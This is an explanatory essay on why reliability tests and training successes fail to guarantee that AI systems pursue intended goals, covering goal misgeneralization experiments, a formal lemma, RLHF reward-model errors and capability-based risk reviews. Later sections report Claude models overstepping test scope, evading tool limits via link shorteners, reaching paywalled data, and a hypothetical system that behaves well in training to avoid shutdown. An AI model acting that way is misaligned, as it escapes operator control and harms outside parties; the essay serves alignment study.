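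Testers could include some mazes with moved cheese among the 999, but coverage is an average over all mazes. If the cheese is out of place in 5% of them, the corner-seeking mouse can miss its forecast in every one of those and still achieve 90% coverage, as long as it stays within the margin in about 95% of the rest.

A forecast can also be accurate without involving the intended goal. If the software predicts how many steps the mouse will run before it stops, its forecasts for the corner-seeking mouse stay accurate wherever the cheese is, because that mouse's route depends only on the walls.

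A forecast of the intended outcome is more useful, because an operator who sees a 0% chance of reaching the cheese can cancel the run. But that forecast is reliable only if someone has already tested the mouse in mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner.

### Single tries and consistent success

An average can also hide how much a system's performance varies between attempts at the same task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this variation in language models with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, and reached 100% when one success among several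 tries was enough.

Across the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only families whose original prompt at least one model in a trial panel had failed. Even so, the strongest models had the ability each family required but did not always use it.

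By contrast, when the corner-seeking mouse runs four mazes that differ only in where the cheese is, it succeeds on every try if the cheese is in the corner and fails on every try if the cheese is nowhere on its route. Extra attempts don't change the result. A wide gap between occasional and consistent success is therefore a sign of lapses, while failing every attempt at a particular variant of a task is a sign of either inability or a wrong goal.

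Testing an agent on a family of task variants with small, deliberate changes could be a decent way to look for wrong goals, but only if the proxy goal and the intended goal would lead to different behavior in at least one variant.

### No single failure rate for every instruction

The ideal competence bound for an agent that takes instructions would be a single failure rate that held for every instruction it could be given. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can have such a bound. In the paper, a goal is an instruction the agent receives, not an aim it acquired in training. A composite goal is a sequence of subgoals to complete in order, such as "reach the north door, then the cheese, then the exit", or a choice among several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals to be completed in order.

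An agent has a uniform failure rate δ if, on every composite goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. Lu and colleagues consider agents whose choices are fully determined by the instruction and the current state, in environments with finitely many states and actions where any state is reachable from any other. If such an agent is not optimal, for every δ below 1 there is some composite goal, possibly a very deep one, on which its chance of success falls below this bound.

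A small weakness in any skill can ruin a task that uses that skill enough times. If an agent is 99% as good as the best policy at crossing a room, and an instruction requires 69 crossings in a row, its chance of success is half the best possible. With 459 crossings, it is below 1%.

The proposition covers only agents without memory, and it requires goals of unlimited depth. An agent whose instructions never exceed ten steps might still have a good uniform rate. A guarantee for a general-purpose agent must therefore specify a set of situations that limits the tasks, which "whatever you ask of it" does not do.

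Instead of a universal rate, Lu and colleagues certify an agent one piece at a time. Take a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Testers offer the agent a series of choices between instructions that require the door to open different numbers of times in n pushes. The point at which its choice switches reveals the probability on which it is acting. If the agent stays within a failure rate δ on these instructions, the estimate differs from the true probability P by at most

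1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For n = 49 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.023, so the agent treats the door as opening between 68% and 72% of the time. The testers must already know the true figure, because the method checks the agent's picture of the world against it.

If the two mice took instructions of this kind, both could earn the certificate, because an accurate picture of the doors helps a mouse whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner.

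### When a reliability guarantee covers the goal

A reliability guarantee limits misaligned behaviour if the measured property is the intended outcome and the guarantee covers every situation in use. Suppose testers could establish that a mouse's regret, measured by the intended goal, is at most ε in every maze it will ever meet. Regret counts any shortfall from the best achievable result, whatever its cause, so the mouse cannot lose more than ε by heading for the corner or for any other reason. Its average regret is also at most ε, however common each maze becomes.

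Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same reasoning in a theorem about training. They assume that developers can train agents in the distinguishing mazes once they identify them, and that the reward signal is reliable there. They acknowledge that in practice a reward function may be wrong in exactly those rare cases. A guarantee about a finished system has the same weak points, because its tests must include the distinguishing situations and score the system correctly there.

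The guarantee is strong mainly because it applies in every maze. In the earlier example, the corner-seeking mouse had a regret of 0.82 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. If one maze in 1,000 is like that, its average regret is 0.00082. The mouse then meets a guarantee of average regret below 0.001 but not a guarantee of regret below 0.001 in every maze, because its regret in those mazes is 820 times that limit.

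Testers can't try every maze, but they can allow for a difference between testing and use if they know how large it is. If no maze is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. Suppose the cheese has been moved in one test maze in 1,000 and in every maze in use, with everything else unchanged, so that k is 1,000. To show that the mouse fails in fewer than 1% of mazes in use, testers must show that it fails in fewer than 0.001% of test mazes, which by the 3/n rule takes 300,000 tests without a failure. If they move the cheese in every test maze, 300 tests are enough. If they never move it, no number of tests is enough.

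A mouse that passes might still have the wrong goal. For example, it could seek yellow things in a building where the cheese is the only yellow object. The difference doesn't harm the operators there, and the guarantee is as good as one about a mouse that seeks cheese. But the guarantee doesn't apply outside the building, or inside it once someone brings in another yellow object, such as a lemon.

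How closely a real system meets these conditions depends on its task. For a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line, distance from the line measures nearly everything the operators care about, and engineers can list the runways, weather and lighting it will encounter. Most of the work needed to align such a controller is therefore work on its reliability. For a general assistant that writes reports and carries out tasks on a computer, nobody has an agreed measure of the intended outcome or a list of the situations it will face, so a bound on its benchmark accuracy is much further from a bound on misaligned behaviour.

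### Safety from limited ability

An upper limit on ability can support safety without any evidence about goals. A mouse that can run only 25 steps won't reach a trap 30 steps away, whether it seeks the cheese, the corner or the trap itself. DARPA's AI Quantified solicitation lists both ability and inability among the things that mathematics might guarantee. A proof of inability might be the program's most useful result for alignment.

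Judgements about the risk from leading models already depend heavily on the models' limited ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger posed by the company's own Claude models. Its argument rests on several claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Others concern how likely hidden misalignment is and how well safeguards would contain it.

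METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

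METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 among its reasons for agreeing that the risk of sabotage was low. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report gave inadequate evidence for its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR still accepted the claim, because later evidence indicated that the model could not do key parts of such research.

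An upper limit on a system's competence is harder to establish than a lower one. Completing a task shows that a system can do it, but a system that fails may be incapable, or it may have had poor instructions, made little effort or pursued something else. If testers put the cheese in a distant room and the corner-seeking mouse goes the other way, they might conclude that it can't reach the cheese, when it never tried. This weakens an argument that is supposed to work whatever the goal, because the wrong goal can make a system look less capable than it is. A little extra training on the task, the check that Shah and colleagues use in their definition, would expose much of the hidden ability.

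Tests also stop providing an upper limit on a system's ability once the system passes them. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests no longer provided a limit for Opus 4.6, and the finding that its ability was limited rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey measures what people who work with the model believe about it, which is useful evidence but much weaker than a bound.

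The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also stops holding as models improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In November 2026, after seeing extensive non-public data, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

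A system's mistakes limit how well it can pursue a wrong goal, and this protection ends sooner as reliability improves. If a plan takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the plan about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the plan about 90% of the time. The same kinds of errors frustrate users, so engineers who fix them for users also make a misaligned system's long plans more likely to succeed. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so they need less reliability than this calculation suggests.

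## Why success in training leaves the learned goal open

Researchers have trained agents much like the corner-seeking mouse in the illustration. In experiments published in 2021 and 2022, video-game agents learned the wrong goal even though every reward they received was correct. A proof from June 2026 shows why perfect scores in training could not have ruled this out. It doesn't establish how often agents learn the wrong goal, or whether today's language models fail for the same reason.

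### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it from the screen image, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. A program generated the levels, which varied enough that the agents couldn't just memorize a sequence of moves. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

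The agents learned to play well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents mostly ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

A score can make this failure look milder than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often in the way. Without that comparison, a reader might think the agent was looking for the coin and often failing to reach it. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin lay in view behind the agent while it kept jumping against the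 right-hand wall.

"Move right" is a guess about what the agents learned, and "go to the wall" fits the training levels equally well. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

The same experiment revealed a second proxy inside the same agent. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates peaked just in front of the wall, and a visible coin did not change them significantly. The actor and the critic had learned from the same levels and rewards but ended up with different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

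When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably in the tests. According to Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of such levels, so it would miss the coin in only 0.8% of all training levels. That small a difference in training score was apparently enough to change which goal the agents learned.

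Varying the goal's location during training doesn't always prevent an agent from relying on a proxy. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though it had become an imperfect guide to the cheese's location long before.

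### Needless shields and a needless question

The anti-expert experiment described earlier is one of several cases that Shah and colleagues collected. In another, an agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collects and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but kill any monster that runs into the agent. One agent, trained on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present, learned to concentrate on shields.

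In tests lasting 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have switched to apples. The grid was unchanged, and the agent had created the new situation itself by destroying the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

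The effect also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked arithmetic examples. Each example had an expression with two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values before giving the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when an expression had none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. The ten examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question".

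### A lemma about ambiguous training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this pattern. The paper is mainly about whether training can make a system report its beliefs honestly, but Lemma 1, which its main result builds on, applies to any goal. The lemma requires three definitions.

The first concerns ability. Let U be the utility function, the score that training is meant to maximize, and assume that it expresses the intended goal correctly. Let S be the set of distributions available for training, where a distribution σ gives the probability of each situation. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every distribution. The agent is robustly capable on S with respect to U if, for every σ in S, its policy achieves the highest possible expected value of U. This standard is demanding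 because an agent fails it by falling even slightly short of that maximum on a single distribution in S.

The second definition, goal-environment ambiguity, concerns training. Let Ũ be some other utility function, and let best(U, σ) be the set of policies with the highest expected U on σ. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

best(U, σ) = best(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S.

The last concerns harm. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ performs very badly as measured by U. Friedl and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "very badly".

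Lemma 1 assumes that a training method may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. Under this assumption, if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ on distributions outside S and performs very badly there as measured by the intended goal.

### The proof in the maze

Let U be a reward for reaching the cheese and Ũ a reward for reaching the corner. S contains every distribution over mazes in which the cheese is in the corner, with the walls arranged in any way.

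1. In all of those mazes, the cheese and the corner are the same square. The two rewards are therefore equal for any route, and the same policies are best for both. Training is ambiguous.
2. Now take a distribution σ̃ of mazes in which the cheese is 20 steps away and no best route to the corner passes over it. With the discount used earlier, the best policy for the cheese earns 0.82, and any best policy for the corner earns 0. So Ũ diverges substantially from U. σ̃ can't belong to S, because on S whatever is best for the corner is also best for the cheese.
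3. Consider a mouse that follows a best policy for the corner on every distribution, inside S and outside it. Such a mouse exists as a mathematical object, because on each distribution some policy is best for the corner.
4. On S, this mouse's policies are best for the corner and therefore, by step 1, best for the cheese. It is robustly capable with respect to the intended goal.
5. By assumption, training may produce any mouse with that property, so it may produce this one. On σ̃, this mouse runs to the corner and earns 0.

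Adding more mazes from S, or enlarging the network, wouldn't change any of these steps.

Adding mazes to S with the cheese outside the corner does help, because the corner-seeking mouse is then no longer optimal in training and step 4 fails. But this only distinguishes seeking the cheese from seeking the corner. The rule "seek the cheese until training is over, then the corner" still earns a perfect score in every training maze. A mouse can't follow that rule because it can't tell when training has ended, but Shah and colleagues imagine a very knowledgeable system that can tell. It behaves well during training because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise.

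### What it means for training to be indifferent

The proof is short because it assumes that training may produce any robustly capable agent. If some of these agents have the wrong goal, then training may produce one of them. The rest of the proof shows that robustly capable agents with the wrong goal exist whenever training is ambiguous.

Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either. The lemma is therefore about what developers can rule out, which is what matters for a guarantee. Suppose some undiscovered property of neural networks meant that training always produced cheese-seeking mice. The developers would be safe, but they couldn't offer a guarantee, because they would have no grounds for excluding the corner-seeking mouse.

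Friedl and colleagues give an example of a method that isn't indifferent, in which training continues until the agent reaches some threshold of capability. This excludes the stuck mouse, but the other two both pass. Developers need a method that treats two equally successful mice differently. They might inspect the network's internal workings, or prove something about which solutions their training method is more likely to produce. They could also look for mazes in which the current mouse falls short, so that the two mice are no longer equally successful. The minimax-regret training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is based on this idea.

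The lemma also applies only when the ambiguity is exact. If the cheese is not in the corner in one training maze in 1,000, the corner-seeking mouse is slightly less than optimal, so the two goals no longer share their best policies and the lemma doesn't apply. Yet the shield-collecting agent went wrong even though its training could distinguish the goals, since it earned points for apples and never for shields. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and a small loss in a rare situation may not change what a network has learned. Exact ambiguity is therefore one way to get the wrong goal, and probably not the most common one.

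### Which goal training favours

Lemma 1 contains no probabilities, so it would be equally true if training produced the cheese-seeking mouse 999 times in 1,000. The experiments don't show how often the failure occurs either, because researchers designed many of them to produce it, as Shah and colleagues point out. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring how often it occurs when researchers vary a feature that stayed fixed in training, which would be much better evidence.

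An optimist can reply that, in practice, training favours some rules over others that fit the data equally well. A mouse that seeks the cheese in mazes with an even number of walls and the corner in the rest would also do perfectly in training, but nobody expects a network to learn that rule. Networks generalize well enough to be useful only because their inductive biases exclude nearly all of the strange rules that fit the data. Perhaps those biases also favour the intended goal, since Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly after seeing only examples with two.

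The reply is correct that the biases are strong, but in CoinRun they favoured the right-hand side, a proxy, over the coin. If training had chosen between the two at random, all ten runs would have been unlikely to agree.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why operators can't rely on a bias to favour what they want. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. The training data didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's preference for colour came from the network's bias. The same network, data and bias give the right result if the operators wanted yellow things and the wrong one if they wanted lines.

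The bias depends on what is easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or has more frequent milestones. They tested an agent that earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

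Whether this is a problem for large language models depends on how easily they can learn the intended goal. Their training text contains many descriptions of what people want, so "do what the user wants" may be a fairly simple rule for them, simpler than "get the coin" is for a network that sees only pixels. But "produce something the user will accept" may be simple too. Shah and colleagues hope that a better understanding of inductive bias will eventually let developers predict which goal a network will learn, and perhaps change it. A theorem showing that a given training method is biased toward the intended goal would remove the premise of Lemma 1. Until someone proves one, a favourable bias is a reason for optimism about a system but can't support a guarantee.

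### Whether behaviour reveals a goal at all

A more basic objection is that "the goal the agent learned" may not refer to anything definite. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any goal if one is free to choose the planner that turns goals into actions.

The objection does expose a weakness in Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. They require an agent to be optimal for some other utility function in the new situations while doing very badly on the intended one. But if a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy is optimal for it, including that of a mouse stuck against a wall. Read literally, the definition therefore counts the stuck mouse as pursuing another goal, although it was meant to exclude such cases. The obvious fix is to restrict which utility functions count as goals, and that requires an assumption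 that doesn't come from the agent's behaviour.

Lemma 1 still holds, because its practical conclusion doesn't refer to the agent's goal. Measured by what the operators want, training may still produce a system that does as well as possible in training but very badly elsewhere. The doubt is only about why it does badly.

In practice, engineers can often tell whether a system failed because it had the wrong goal or because it lacked the ability to achieve its goal, and the distinction matters because the remedies differ. The clearest case is a robot whose programmers wrote down its goal and a search procedure for achieving it. If the search gets stuck and the robot stands still, engineers can read the goal in the code instead of inferring it from the robot's behaviour.

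Researchers can test which goal a policy has learned by building a situation in which the candidate goals call for different moves, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. They can also retrain the agent briefly. Armstrong and colleagues used a method that proposed two candidate goals, roughly "go right" and "get the coin", from images of the new levels, and a person picked the correct one. The agent, originally trained for 200 million steps, then practised for another 100,000, scored by its own estimate of that goal. Its success rate rose from 59.13% to 71.70%. Since the extra practice was only 0.05% of the original training, the agent presumably already had most of the skill it needed.

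A calculation can sometimes indicate whether a system is pursuing a goal. In a small grid where the only possible goals were to reach one square or another, Langosco and colleagues computed the probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent rather than a fixed rule. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and got lost when its starting point moved.

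These tests still depend on assumptions, mainly that the possible goals are few and simple and that an agent pursuing one is reasonably good at it. The assumptions are safe for a mouse in a grid, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments plausible goals are hard to identify in advance and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. A language model that can discuss almost anything is a much harder case than any of their environments.

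### Consistent and inconsistent errors

One way to study language models without guessing their goals is to ask whether they fail in the same way each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, which would make the superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal an unlikely outcome. With Hägele and colleagues, Sohl-Dickstein later tested a version of this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI*, the study that put each question to a model at least 30 times. They define

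error = bias² + variance
error-incoherence = variance / error.

Error-incoherence is 0 if a model's errors are the same every time and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. Their tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

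Harder questions don't fully explain the drop in consistency with longer reasoning described earlier. Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, and the longer half had much higher error-incoherence at similar accuracy. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget made errors somewhat more consistent, as did combining several attempts.

A little algebra shows what the measure captures in the software tasks, where each attempt passes or fails a series of tests. If a model passes a test with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, so for a single test

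error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

On a single test, this measure of incoherence is just the success rate. If a model's pass rate improves from 10% to 90%, its score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so it counts as far more incoherent than before. The measure is more informative over several tests. A model that passes each of two tests half the time scores 0.5, while one that always passes the first and never the second scores 0, although both have the same average pass rate.

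*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the Hot Mess paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper's presentation confuses it with the ordinary meaning. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* sets that objection aside and argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion.

The first objection seems right, at least for the software tasks. The measure shows whether results repeat, but the worry about wrong goals is whether actions serve a purpose. A burglar who tries a different house every night and gets into one in five has very uneven results, even though his goal never changes.

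### Competent actions that nobody wanted

Recent incidents with Anthropic's models show how a failure can be both irregular and purposeful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope, and its actions affected real people and organizations.

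If each run counts as a pass or a fail, the success rate is 34 out of 43, so error-incoherence is 0.79. By that measure, most of the error is inconsistency. But when Anthropic assessed its models' cybersecurity incidents in September, it found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they were set, except in some cases when they tried to halt the task. Harmful actions can be irregular even when the aim behind them stays the same.

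Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, described milder examples. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

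Getting around a limit with a link shortener takes some understanding of how the limit works, so these failures are clearly different from that of the stuck mouse. The pattern also resembles a proxy goal. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" lead to the same behaviour until a limit gets in the way, so every restriction is a situation that distinguishes the two goals.

But at least three explanations fit these actions. Claude may have met few such restrictions in training and learned the simpler goal, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or its training may have rewarded finished tasks even when it broke a limit to finish them, in which case Claude faithfully learned a wrong objective. Or Claude may have misjudged the situation, mistaking a deliberate restriction for a technical fault or a real form for part of a test. That would be a failure of ability, even though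 the behavior looked competent. The four kinds of action don't show which explanation is correct, and different incidents may well have different explanations.

The incidents don't suggest a hidden long-term aim either, because fetching a blocked page is a natural step in the task at hand. A list of incidents can't show how common the behaviour is, because that also requires counting the times Claude met a restriction and stopped.

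Experiments can narrow the choice, as they did in CoinRun. Anthropic edited the record of what the model had seen in one of the cybersecurity incidents, so that it pointed more plainly to a real setting. Even with the edited record, Claude Mythos 5 carried out attacks, though it acknowledged more readily that it might do real harm. This is evidence that mistaken belief was not the full explanation, at least in this case. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack. A similar test for the October cases would be to tell Claude explicitly that a restriction is deliberate and see whether it still looks for a way round it.

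Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* proposes a reading between a single wrong goal and a hot mess. It speculates that current models seek apparent success, meaning they try to appear to have done well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives, and that much of this behaviour comes from a jumble of motivations and bad habits. A mouse could similarly have no representation of the corner, only habits such as "turn left at junctions" and "keep to the top wall" that usually take it there, and its operators would lose the cheese as often as if it were seeking the corner.

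If Redwood Research is right, the proxy is a problem for developers because apparent success and real success earn the same reward whenever the person or program scoring the task can't tell them apart. Training on more tasks of that kind doesn't reward real success over apparent success.

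## When the goal is learned from human feedback

A programmer can write down a reward for reaching the cheese, but nobody knows how to write one for giving good answers to all kinds of questions. Developers of language models therefore often learn the reward from people's judgements, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can test how well the learned reward predicts new judgements, but a good result does not guarantee anything about the finished system, because training changes which answers the system gives.

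### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. One participant in PRISM, a public set of such comparisons, asked who the South African president was and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. Developers use many comparisons like this to fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number r for each answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard assumption:

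probability of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

An answer that scores 2 points more than another should therefore win about 88% of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted win rates.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model's policy so that its answers score well. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it was before this step. The policy π should maximize

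average r − τ × KL(π, π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved, and τ sets the price of moving them.

Suppose a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but the reward model gives its top score to an explanation with a cat emoji in place of every space. If one in 10,000 test answers from the old policy has that style and the reward model is right about the rest, its accuracy is 99.99%. Without a penalty for moving away from the old policy, the policy with the highest score gives the emoji answer every time, and the reward model is wrong about every answer to that request. Testing more answers from the old policy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the measured accuracy would stay at about 99.99%.

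*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) gives the emoji example and calls the problem an error-regret mismatch. The reward model has low error on its data, but a policy that is optimal for it has large regret. Training itself produces the distribution shift that causes this mismatch.

### What makes data safe

In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri sets out the guarantee that developers would like to have. R is the true reward, R̂ is the reward model, and the data distribution D gives the probability of each combination of a state and an action in the data. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a permitted error ε and a permitted regret L, the distribution D is safe if a policy π̂ has a regret below L whenever two conditions hold:

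- The average of |R̂ − R| / range(R) over D is at most ε, where range(R) is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward.
- π̂ is optimal for R̂.

The definition covers every reward model and policy that meet these conditions, even if training is unlikely to produce them, so a single bad combination makes the data unsafe.

The paper's positive theorem requires the data distribution D to give every state-action pair positive probability. For any permitted regret above zero, such data are safe if ε, the bound on the reward model's average error, is small enough. A pair with probability d contributes d times its error to the average, so its error can't exceed ε/d. As ε shrinks, the reward model becomes accurate everywhere, and eventually every policy that is optimal for it has regret within the permitted limit.

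How small ε has to be depends on the rarest state and action. The data are safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × range(J)/range(R) × min D × L.

Here γ is the discount factor (0.99 for the mouse), range(J) is the gap between the best and worst expected total reward of any policy, and min D is the smallest probability of any state-action pair in the data. The product (1 − γ) × range(J)/range(R) depends on the environment and is at most 1. With a product of 1, a smallest probability of one in a million and a permitted regret of 0.1, the error must be below about 7 in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, it would take more than 40 million test judgements without a mistake just to show that completely wrong scores are this rare.

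Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much. A language model also has far more than a million combinations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 strings of 20 words. At least one must have a probability of about 10^−94 or less, so the required error is below 10^−95.

If people judge only routes through mazes with the cheese in the corner, min D is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The reward model may have learned to reward reaching the corner rather than the cheese and still have no error on its data, which is the ambiguity behind Lemma 1.

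### When no data are safe

Developers would more naturally fix ε and L in advance and then look for suitable data. The data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the data give everything it does a total probability below ε. A reward model could then give the highest possible reward to everything this policy does and be correct elsewhere. Its average error would be below ε because it is wrong only on a small part of the data, but the bad policy would be optimal for it because that policy earns the maximum reward at every step.

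No data distribution can guarantee a regret below L if there are at least 1/ε policies, each with a regret of at least L, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state. This is a corollary, and ε is the permitted error. If ε is 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. Because they don't overlap, at least one of them gets 1% or less of the data distribution's total probability. A reward model could overrate everything that policy does and stay within the permitted error.

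This hardly matters for the mouse. Policies that never overlap must differ in their first move from any starting square, so a mouse with four possible moves has at most four such policies, and the corollary applies only if the permitted error is 25% or more. A chatbot can have far more, because each possible answer is a different first move. Fluri and colleagues argue that a harmful reply can be written in many styles, each rare in the data, and that one policy per style soon reaches the number the corollary requires. Cutting the permitted error to 0.1% raises that number to a thousand, which may not be hard to reach either.

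For training without a penalty, the paper also gives an exact test of whether data are safe, written as a set of linear inequalities. But writing them down requires the true reward and a full description of the environment, so the test works only in toy problems.

Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. Data count as unsafe if one disastrous reward model fits them, even if no real network would learn it. Deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and a reward model that penalizes bomb instructions in 99 styles may well penalize them in the hundredth. They offer the mismatch as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. They leave open how many real failures it explains, and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. That seems about right,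 since the theorems remove a guarantee but don't show that failure is likely.

### The price of moving away from the reference policy

The KL penalty should help, because it discourages the policy from producing answers that were rare in the data. Suppose the data cover every state and action, and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error then guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. This guarantees only an improvement on the reference policy, which may itself be poor.

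A weaker form of the negative result still holds. Data are still unsafe if they give the actions of some worst possible policy a probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a finite constant that depends on the environment, the penalty and the permitted regret. For RLHF with the KL penalty, the data are unsafe if every prompt has some bad answer to which the reference policy gives a sufficiently small probability. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

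The penalty can fail to prevent a harmful answer that is rare under the reference policy. A policy that always gives an answer with reference probability p incurs a penalty of τ × ln(1/p), which is only 13.8τ for a one-in-a-million answer. Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 0.1, every ordinary answer scores 1, and a one-in-a-million harmful answer mistakenly scores 3 instead of 0. Always giving the harmful answer then scores 3 − 1.38 = 1.62 after the penalty, while the reference policy scores about 1. The best policy under this objective gives the harmful answer more than 99% of the time, yet the mistake adds only three millionths to the reward model's average error.

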